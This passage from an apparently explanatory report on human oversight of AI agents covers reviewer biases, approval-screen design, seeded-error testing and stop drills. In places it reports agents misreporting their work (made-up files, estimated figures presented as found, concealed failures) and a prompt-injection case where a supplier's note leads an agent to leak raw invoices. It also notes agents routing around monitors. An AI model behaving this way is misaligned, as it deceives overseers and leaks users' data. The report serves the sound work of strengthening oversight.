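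A related bias is anchoring, in which a reviewer who sees an AI system's decision before forming their own is more likely to agree with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists anchoring among the obstacles to overseeing agents but doesn't quantify it. The closest measurement is in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 employees of a technology firm used three kinds of summary to judge answers that an agent had found on the web. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

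That is consistent with anchoring, since these reviewers followed the agent's route instead of considering others. But each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Only two of the tasks had wrong answers, and nobody judged a case before seeing the agent's answer.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many similar requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who "stop paying close attention" to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, cites an approval rate of 93% for these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode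 that bypasses the requests altogether.

A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

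Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with that classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and those who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others in ways besides tiredness. Still, the figures are well below even the 30% the shop assumed for a tired reviewer when it set its gate. At 13.6%, with the shop's other figures unchanged, a review would break even only if each error caught saved about €1,470.

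The last problem, loss of skill, takes longer to develop. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of automation* (1983) that automation takes away the routine work through which people keep their skills, yet people need those skills when the automation fails. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. The differences between skill levels suggest that programmers who lost skill would fix fewer defects, but the study compared different people, so it can't show that anyone has lost skill.

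Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity, but that isn't a measure of lost skill. Testing Bainbridge's irony directly would require following the same reviewers for months and measuring how well they do the work unaided.

### Whether adding a person improves the result

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, run before agents became common. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. When the person was stronger, the combination did 0.46 better than the person alone, but when the AI was stronger, it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

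The losses came mainly in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created content showed gains, according to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect, so the loss might have been specific to older systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which continues that meta-analysis and adds new studies automatically, makes this less likely. It shows the same pattern, with people and AI together doing better on average than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone.

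This is discouraging for checkpoints, because approving an action is a decision, and the AI often performs better than the reviewer. But these studies measured average performance, and an overseer's main job is to prevent serious harm. A reviewer who slightly lowers average performance could still be worth having if they stop the few disasters that the software misses.

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Blocking a command whenever either the classifier or the tester objected would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The comparison is a little unfair to human reviewers, since the testers had to deal with a stream of routine requests. Someone who saw only the few cases that the software couldn't settle might have been more alert.

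Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work, where they know the subject better but also have other things to do.

### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires, and that the current design of agents contributes to this.

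One argument is that people who use an agent have to supervise it while pursuing their own goals. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people fall back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. As users do less of the work themselves, they understand it less and become worse at judging it. Their approvals may then become training data. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, agents could learn to write more of those summaries, which would make careful review even harder.

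The final step is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. The earlier steps have more support, although the evidence is weaker for lasting damage to skills than for lapses of attention.

They want developers to add friction at chosen points. A reviewer could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, which guards against anchoring. At a high-stakes step, the screen could require the reviewer to name the assumption the approval rests on, and the agent would wait until the reviewer had explicitly verified the step. Developers should also help reviewers regain situation awareness, an understanding of what the system is doing and why it matters. For instance, once an agent has finished a logical unit of work and software has checked everything that needs no judgement, the agent could show the reviewer all the changes together.

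Deployers would help reviewers stay attentive and keep their skills. They could enforce breaks, divide long tasks into shifts, and rotate people between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Reviewers would regularly do the underlying work without AI. Training would teach them what errors to expect, how fluent output differs from correct output, and how to notice when their attention is flagging. Reviewers also shouldn't benefit from an approval or have to meet output targets that penalize careful work.

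Deployers could also watch for signs of trouble, such as review times falling while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

They consider three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The programming study gives the objection some support. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the rise, but people do seem to improve when they find out what they missed, which someone who approves requests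 all day rarely does.

The improvement may also be fragile. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but reply that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that explanations can themselves be wrong or encourage too much trust. No screen can cure the fatigue of a long session either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed such misplaced trust in their last study, when they gave 12 new participants an improved display that linked a checklist of requirements to the agent's steps. Accuracy was 77%, against 73% with the old display, which is not a meaningful difference in so small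 a study. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old display.

The remaining objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's ratings won't help if people prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones. A more immediate version of the objection is that an automated checker may already do better than a person at many checkpoints. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals can accommodate this, since they include automated checks before human review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

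### What reviewers want from the work

A reviewer who finds the job pointless is unlikely to do it well for long. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people who had just overseen an AI system what would have helped. They ran two workshops in computer science and two in psychology, with three participants in each. All 12 participants had experience grading students' work.

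In the first of two sessions, each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. In the second session, the groups designed a better screen on paper.

Faas and colleagues identified four needs in the discussions. Participants wanted to know their role and responsibilities. They wanted to understand what the AI was good at and how it reached a grade. They wanted to contribute something that mattered, such as saving a student from failing unfairly. They also wanted contact with other reviewers and, in some groups, with the AI as a kind of colleague.

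The researchers combined these needs with SMART, a model from work psychology that describes good work as stimulating, supportive of mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. The result is 12 points for a designer to consider:

| Group | What to consider | Examples from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | 1. Variety in the skills people use; 2. A meaningful contribution | A separate area for students near the pass mark |
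| Mastery | 3. Understanding of the AI; 4. Understanding of the oversight role; 5. Feedback on progress and effect | The AI's average certainty for each type of exercise |
| Autonomous | 6. Choice of when to act; 7. Choice of how to monitor and intervene | Saving answers for later, sorting and grouping them |
| Relational | 8. Contact with peers; 9. A connection to the people affected; 10. The relationship with the AI | Sharing unusual answers, adding comments for students |
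| Tolerable | 11. A manageable load; 12. A clear division between the person's tasks and the AI's | Asking the AI to grade again instead of correcting grades by hand |

Some of these points conflict. An AI that chats like a colleague may make the work more pleasant but the reviewer less critical. More freedom in how to work can leave people unsure what their job is. Faas and colleagues therefore offer these points as considerations rather than rules.

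Two groups replaced the "accept" button with a single button for finishing the whole task, because deciding on every answer drew them back into grading. This could work for the shop's daily review of small refunds, where the reviewer is looking for patterns, but a gate still needs explicit approval for each case.

The workshops collected people's preferences but didn't measure whether the new designs helped them find errors. Some of those preferences could do harm. Participants liked to concentrate on answers that were easy or enjoyable to check, or on those where the AI was least certain, and reviewers who did either would miss the AI's confident mistakes.

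### An approval screen for one refund

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what an approval screen should contain. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is harmless, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

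Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to decide on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action and its arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
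| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last screen did better than the plain log by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the arrangement may have made no difference. Volunteers who know they are judging requests are also likely to be more suspicious than an employee who sees one bad request a month.

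For the €500 refund, Eva's screen could look like this:

| Part of the screen | What Eva sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay €500 to the card used for order 5512 | The payment request itself |
| Rule | The relevant sentence of the refund policy, word for word | Refund policy, version 3 |
| Evidence | The order, the photo and the delivery record, with a note that there is no damage report from the courier | The original records |
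| Consequence | This would be the third refund to this address in 30 days, €1,120 in total | A calculation from the payment records |
| What cannot be undone | The shop can't recall the money once the bank has accepted the payment | The payment system's rules |
| Alternatives | Send a new lamp, refund part of the price, or do nothing yet | The shop's list of permitted remedies |
| Decision | Approve, change the amount, refuse, ask for more evidence, or pass to the supervisor | Eva |

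**The action.** The screen shows the amount and recipient from the request the software will execute, because a description such as "resolve the customer's complaint" could cover almost anything. But exact details aren't enough, since 86% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they could read it. Eva also needs to see the rule beside the action, so that she doesn't have to check the refund against the policy from memory.

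Each item of evidence opens the original record. A missing item is marked as missing, since an empty space is easy to overlook. The consequence line gives Eva a fact she would otherwise have to work out from the log, without calling the refund suspicious. A single line may be too short for a complicated case. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people using either of the two fullest screens approved 7 of 30 harmful requests when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. For those cases, the screen should set out the chain step by step.

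A note on **what cannot be undone** belongs next to the approval button, along with the latest time the shop can still cancel. Eva can reasonably spend less time reviewing an action that she can reverse later. The experiments didn't test this element separately.

The reviewer's screen should show alternatives to the agent's proposal. If Eva sees only one proposal, she may consider only whether it is acceptable, when a replacement lamp might be better for everyone. People in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to see the paths the agent hadn't taken and the information it had looked for but not found. The alternatives should come from the shop's policy, because an agent that chose them could list only options worse than its own proposal.

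**The decision.** When the agent in those studies asked for approval, several participants wanted to suggest something else instead of accepting or refusing. Eva can do this by changing the amount, and the software then has to apply all the rules again to the new amount. Refusing should take no more effort than approving. If a refusal needs a written reason and an approval needs one click, a tired reviewer will approve. The shop could ask for a short reason in both cases.

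People may find it easier to object to a plan than to a single action. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, but only 3% of permission requests. A designer could therefore let a reviewer correct the plan early, when changes take little work. The reviewer would still have to approve dangerous actions, because an agent may not follow its plan.

For the largest refunds, the shop could also show Eva the order, the photo and the policy first, and ask her to enter the amount she thinks is right. The software would show the agent's proposal only after she has done so, and would point out any difference.

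### Why the agent's own summary is not enough

A paragraph in which the agent explains what it did may be wrong or incomplete in the same places as the work, though it would be much simpler to show Eva.

In one of the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant believed a food-ordering agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, although the basket in the browser held only two. In another task, on the price of aquarium passes, the agent couldn't find the youth price in six of 12 attempts and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

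Agents can also conceal failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that ran into obstacles gave unsupported results, substituted other sources for unavailable ones, or made up files. Telling the agent to report every obstacle might help, but Eva couldn't tell from a smooth summary whether it had done so. If the agent couldn't open the customer's photo, she needs to know before she approves the refund.

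A checklist has the same weakness if it relies on the agent's account. The improved display based its green ticks on the agent's own record, so it still ticked requirements that the agent wrongly believed it had met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

Hossain and colleagues instead take the evidence from a recorder that logs the agent's tool calls and tracks which files came from which data. In a separate test without people, their monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. It added about 24 milliseconds per check. A record like this is better evidence than the agent's own account, but a missed violation never reaches the reviewer's screen. The test also assumed complete and trustworthy logs, and the monitor found fewer violations when the logs were partial.

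The summary can still help a reviewer navigate a long case. On Eva's screen, it should appear below the recorded facts, under a heading such as "the agent's explanation", and the software should flag any statement in it that conflicts with the log.

### What the remedies cost in time

Eva can't study a seven-part screen for every small action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who had to approve all 18 actions of a simulated day spent about eight seconds on each. The experiment also tested an obvious way to save time, which is to let people set rules in advance.

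The 113 participants worked outside the software industry. The agent handled email, travel and shopping for them, and seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The first group was asked to approve each action. In the second, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data.

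| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests to the participant | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| An AI model first, then the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The rules reduced interruptions but gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most decisions. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show why. Yan also added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and the gap between that group and the AI-model group wasn't statistically reliable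 after correction for multiple tests.

Limits set in advance therefore leave a reviewer with fewer decisions only if they determine the outcome of a request. The shop's ban on refunds above the order price does this, but a rule to ask about every unusual refund creates more requests for the reviewer.

The other remedies differ widely in cost and in how well anyone has tested them. The estimates for untested remedies below assume the shop's two reviewers and its 50 gated cases a day:

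| Remedy | Evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the exact action | Tested with volunteers, with fewer harmful approvals | 7 seconds more per decision |
| Adding the rule, the history and the consequence | Tested, with a further reduction | 10 seconds more per decision |
| Linking a checklist to the agent's steps | Tested on 12 people, with no clear gain in accuracy and more false confidence | 12 seconds less per answer |
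| Running an automated check first | Tested by Anthropic and by Hossain and colleagues, and blocks most dangerous actions | Almost none for the reviewer, but it stops some legitimate work |
| Deciding before seeing the proposal | Proposed for agents | 25 minutes a day, at 30 seconds per case |
| Practice without AI | Proposed for agents | 48 minutes a day, at two hours a week for each reviewer |
| Rotation and breaks | Proposed for agents | Depends on the length of breaks and handovers |

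Some of the proposed remedies come from earlier work outside agent oversight. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce overreliance. They also caution that users may dislike systems that do this. An organization that adds such a step should expect complaints and should probably reserve it for cases where a mistake would be serious.

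The two additions with a daily estimate would take 73 of the 200 minutes the shop's reviewers have left after their planned work. Rotation is harder with only two people, because both already know the refunds and there is nobody else to take over. They could swap between large refunds and the sample of delivery answers halfway through the day. Each could also handle a few refund requests from start to finish without the agent, which would give them a break from approving and keep them in practice.

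## Testing whether the oversight works

Suppose the online shop's log shows that reviewers approved 990 of the last 1,000 large refunds. The reviewers may have been alert and refused the only ten requests that were wrong. But they may also have been inattentive. If 100 requests were wrong and they refused ten at random, they would have caught about one, and the shop would have paid about 99 refunds it shouldn't have.

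Four measures tell the two cases apart:

| Measure | How to work it out | Alert reviewer | Absent-minded reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Wrong requests refused, divided by all wrong requests | 10 of 10 | 1 of 100 |
| Sound outputs wrongly overridden | Sound requests refused, divided by all sound requests | 0 of 990 | 9 of 900 |
| Time to intervene | From the faulty action to the moment someone stops it | Before payment | Never, for 99 refunds |
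| Harm left after intervention | Loss that still occurs, minus anything recovered | None | 99 wrong payments, minus any money returned |

The share of errors caught means little without the share of sound outputs overridden, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every error.

An organisation can shorten its time to intervene more easily if it knows where the delay occurs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides this time into the time until software flags a problem, the time until a person looks, and the time until the problem stops. In an incident at OpenAI, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Almost 90% of the delay came after the review began, so a faster alarm would have helped very little.

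If a fault made the shop's agent pay every small refund twice, the same delay would be expensive. At 15 refunds an hour and €60 each, the agent would make about 42 extra payments, worth €2,520, before it was stopped. Stopping it as soon as the review began would limit the loss to about €270.

### Planting errors on purpose

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. A seeded-error test solves this by planting known errors among real cases. The shop could run one as follows:

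1. **Choose realistic errors.** Take them from past incidents, and vary the type and difficulty.
2. **Mix them into normal work at a stated rate.** Three in every 100 gated cases would do. Add some invented requests that are sound, to measure wrong refusals.
3. **Keep them from taking effect.** The payment tool rejects every test request, whatever the reviewer decides. Someone checks this block before the test starts.
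4. **Score the result.** Record each decision and how long it took, then tell the reviewer which cases were tests.
5. **Repeat the test after each system change.** This includes a new model, a redesigned screen or a different refund policy.

The score depends heavily on which errors are planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different errors, but the shop should still plant some requests with a missing delivery record as well as some with a wrong amount.

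*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design that can measure false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. For each paper, the AI systems review one clean copy and three copies with up to four errors each, at three levels of severity. Spreading the errors across copies keeps them sparse, as they typically are in real papers.

Reviewers should also have no more time or information during the test than on an ordinary day. If they normally have five minutes per refund, a test that allows ten would be a poor measure of their everyday performance. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial summaries for a planted wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine.

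To test the whole workflow, the shop also has to plant errors at the start, because errors planted only in the reviewer's queue test only the reviewer. Suppose software passes 80% of wrong requests to a person, who catches 75% of those. The workflow as a whole catches 60%, but a test of the reviewer alone would show 75%.

### What 45 out of 60 means

Suppose the reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors. The catch rate is 75%, but another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n the number of errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

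(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The 70% catch rate the shop assumed when it set its gate falls within that interval. If the reviewers also refused three of 60 sound test requests, the rate of wrong refusals would be 5%, with an interval from about 2% to 14%.

Sixty errors are too few to detect a moderate change. If the shop updated its model and the reviewers then caught 36 of 60, their catch rate would have fallen from 75% to 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about 32 points to a rise of about 2. Measuring a catch rate of 75% to within five points either way takes about 290 errors.

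These numbers also determine how long a test lasts. The shop has 50 gated cases a day, so if it plants errors in three of every 100 cases, it can plant 1.5 a day. Planting 60 errors would take 40 working days, and planting 290 would take most of a year. The shop could test faster by planting errors more often, but that would make the test less like ordinary work.

### Why the score is probably too high

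People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% of images did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

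A seeded-error test can make reviewers more vigilant than usual because it makes errors more common. If one request in 1,000 is normally wrong and the test adds three in every 100, reviewers meet errors about 30 times as often as usual. In real cancer screening and baggage checks, targets appear in well under 1% of cases (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). All this research concerns visual search, so the effect of rarity may be larger or smaller for someone reading refund requests. No standard correction exists, so the shop should treat 75% as optimistic.

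An organisation could plant errors permanently, so that reviewers always work under test conditions. Some evidence supports this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found in an experiment that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case. A second reviewer may therefore be as good a use of the organisation's time.

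### What airports have learned

Airport security has used permanent seeding the longest. Software projects images of weapons and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. The screeners knew about the practice and learned immediately whether a threat they had reported was a test.

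Screeners who detected more projected images also found more real prohibited items in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle the items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items overall, which was lower than their scores on the projected images. Buser and colleagues conclude that a screener who scores 90% on projected images shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real threats.

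Comparing individual reviewers takes many more planted errors than rating a team. Buser and colleagues use a measure called reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences in ability rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough first indication. For scores that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 images. At 1.5 planted errors a day, the shop would need roughly ten to twenty months to plant that many for each of its two reviewers, and until then it has no sound basis for disciplining either of them over a test score.

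The airport's test also became less informative as average scores rose towards 90%, because the scores no longer distinguished well between screeners. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images. Planted errors need regular replacement, especially the ones everybody catches. The airport data also contained no usable count of false alarms.

Who runs the test can also affect the results. *Aviation Security* (2019), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, compared covert tests run by airport staff with the same tests run by headquarters staff of the Transportation Security Administration. The airport teams recorded higher detection rates at passenger checkpoints. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same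 bag. Reviewers at the shop would likewise soon recognise planted requests if every one came from a customer account created that morning.

There is much less research on people who oversee AI. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was effectively a seeded-error test. Apollo Research has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, report that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

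### Documenting the arrangement

A seeded-error test shows how well reviewers perform, but it may not show who was supposed to do what. The template by Gaube and colleagues records this for the work itself and for each level of oversight. Their hiring case concerns software that scores recorded job interviews:

| Part of the template | Main entries in the hiring case |
|---|---|
| Task | Assess how well applicants fit the job, with the risk of scoring some of them unfairly low |
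| AI system | Transcribes the answers and scores fit from 0 to 100%, after training on 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor audio reduces accuracy, especially for people whose first language isn't English |
| People and organisation | A hiring manager decides whom to interview in person, may ignore the score, and is responsible for finishing quickly |
| Oversight technology | The manager sees warnings about audio quality and transcription errors. A technician sees fairness measures for groups |
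| Oversight personnel | The manager judges whether the score is usable for each applicant, the technician watches overall performance, and compliance officers assess reported problems |
| Monitoring and decisions | All of them follow their training and use their own discretion |
| Intervention | The manager can assess an applicant without the score. The technician or compliance officers can stop the scoring |

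Completing the template can expose a conflict before anyone uses the system. Here, the person who must check each score is also responsible for finishing quickly, and the case lists limited time as a risk to oversight. The table also shows that the warnings would miss any prejudice the software learned from the 1,000 earlier applicants. A clear recording would produce a good transcript and an unfair score with no warning to the manager, and only the technician's group figures might reveal the problem.

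The template can't show whether the manager ever disagrees with a score. Users are invited to state a measurable result of oversight, such as a lower error rate, but the hiring case doesn't include one. It also doesn't specify how bad a transcript must be before the manager should ignore the score. Gaube and colleagues let each team leave out points, but with these left out, a manager who accepted every score could still match the description. A tester could check this by having actors record strong interviews with poor audio, then counting how often the manager notices that the scores are too low.

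### The checklist of May 2026

The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* comes closer to asking for such a test. It is a self-assessment for EU institutions, and the EDPS states that it isn't a formal compliance tool. One part covers any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and the other applies where operators supervise the system and can intervene.

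Among other things, an organisation checks whether it

- measures error detection, override frequency and reaction time;
- has more than one person independently review decisions with serious effects;
- limits each operator's workload and gives operators no other tasks while they oversee;
- periodically tests how people decide without the system;
- regularly injects "red team" anomalies, and records how accurately and quickly operators respond;
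- audits a sample of decisions, for example 10%, that includes different outcomes.

The EDPS wants anomaly injections used only where they don't affect individuals or impair the operators' work. Spain's AESIA is stricter and rules out deliberate errors in live use. Reliably blocking test payments addresses much of AESIA's concern at the shop, but a similar safeguard would be harder to provide for an insulin pump.

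The checklist would flag an organisation that has never measured its reviewers, or that expects them to answer customers' calls between decisions. But it sets no pass mark, so an organisation whose reviewers caught 20% of planted errors could still tick the box for measuring error detection. The checklist also doesn't mention correct outputs that people wrongly override, or the harm that remains after they intervene.

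Auditing a 10% sample, as in the last stage of the Utah acne pilot, would find errors slowly, but it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

### Drills of the stop control

The checklist includes a question about whether operators can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, but none about whether anyone has tried. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The law firm DLA Piper, in its commentary on the checklist, *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), suggests asking who has the authority to pause the system and how quickly they can do it, which operators can find out by running a drill.

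A shop that uses an AI agent to issue refunds could hold a drill on a Saturday evening, when the supervisor is at home. A test agent starts sending fake refunds to an account the shop controls. The organiser records when someone notices, when they decide to act, when they press the stop button and when the last payment goes out. Any payments that go out after the button is pressed are the most revealing result, because they show what the button doesn't stop. Those payments may already have been in the queue, or a second agent may still be working on the task. Pistillo and colleagues note that monitors often block only a single action, which leaves an agent free to look for another route.

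The drill should continue after the agent stops. Staff need to process urgent refunds by hand, then restart the agent without paying anyone twice. In the air traffic case by Gaube and colleagues, many organisations keep a backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. The shop can rehearse on a copy of its system first, but this won't show whether the live agent's payment credentials stop working, so at least one drill has to run on the live system, at a quiet hour.

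### Reviews after a failure

When a wrong refund gets through, the EDPS approach is to search step by step for the underlying reason, in a root-cause analysis, instead of blaming Eva, who approved it. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can shift responsibility from designers to individual overseers, who become scapegoats.

The categories on a review form can determine what the review concludes. GAO describes a tool that TSA testers use to record why a screener missed an item. Its three main categories are that the screener didn't know the procedure, carried it out incorrectly, or didn't think it was important enough. All three describe the screener, so a tester has no obvious place to record a poor image or a rushed queue.

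The shop's review should examine the system before considering Eva's knowledge and attention. It should check whether the request reached her before the payment went out, whether her screen showed the fact that would have revealed the error, how many cases were waiting, and whether she could have refused without asking a manager. Planting a copy of the case among her colleague's requests can also help. If the colleague misses it too, more training for Eva probably isn't the answer, though a single result isn't conclusive.

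Someone also has to act on what a review finds. In 2015, TSA set up a process for fixing weaknesses across the agency. Its inspectors submitted nine that they had found in covert tests, but by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them through the process. In some cases, the agency took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. Each finding at the shop should have an owner and a deadline, and the shop should plant the same error again after the repair.

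### When to redesign

The shop should decide before testing which results would require a change, since it is easy to explain away a bad score afterwards. These signs would justify one:

| Sign | What to examine first |
|---|---|
| Few overrides and a low catch rate | Time per case, and whether refusing is harder than approving |
| Reviewers wrongly refuse many sound requests | Unclear rules or misleading warnings |
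| Different reviewers miss the same planted error | Information missing from the screen |
| Customers' appeals repeatedly succeed | The agent's rules, and what reviewers see of the customer's side |
| The time from flag to action keeps growing | Staffing, and the number of cases the software flags |
| Payments continue after a stop | Queued actions, other agents and account permissions |

The backlog can grow quickly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags for a team that reviews about 50 a week. At that rate, the last flag would wait almost two years, so an organisation needs a plan to pause the system well before the queue reaches that length.

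Frequent correct overrides show that reviewers are alert, but they are also a warning about the system. The EDPS says a system that often needs human intervention to work properly or avoid harm is badly designed and shouldn't go into production until its risks have been addressed. If Eva has to correct one in five refunds, the shop should fix the agent before hiring another reviewer.

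## Whether oversight should be designed in or added afterwards

A shop that built its own refund agent can fix it when reviewers keep finding mistakes, but a company that bought its software usually can't change it and has to add safeguards around it. Researchers disagree about whether designing oversight in or adding it afterwards is better in principle, partly because they mean different things by "designed in".

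### Three questions in one dispute

The phrase can answer any of these questions:

- **When does someone build the oversight?** They can do it before the system goes into use or after.
- **Where does it sit?** It can be inside the application or apart from it.
- **What carries it?** It can be an interface, such as a screen with a stop button, or an institution, such as a committee with the power to refuse a purchase.

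Faas and colleagues separate some of this when they note that oversight can happen at design time, at run time or on later inspection, and that a person or an institution can carry it out. An answer to one question doesn't settle the others:

| Arrangement | When | Where | What carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's payment step waits for a reviewer | Before launch | Inside | Interface |
| A company connects an old purchasing system to a central approval service | After launch | Apart | Interface |
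| An automatic check replaces most of a coding agent's approval requests | After launch | Inside | Software alone |
| A city council votes on whether the police may use a camera system | Before use | Apart | Institution |

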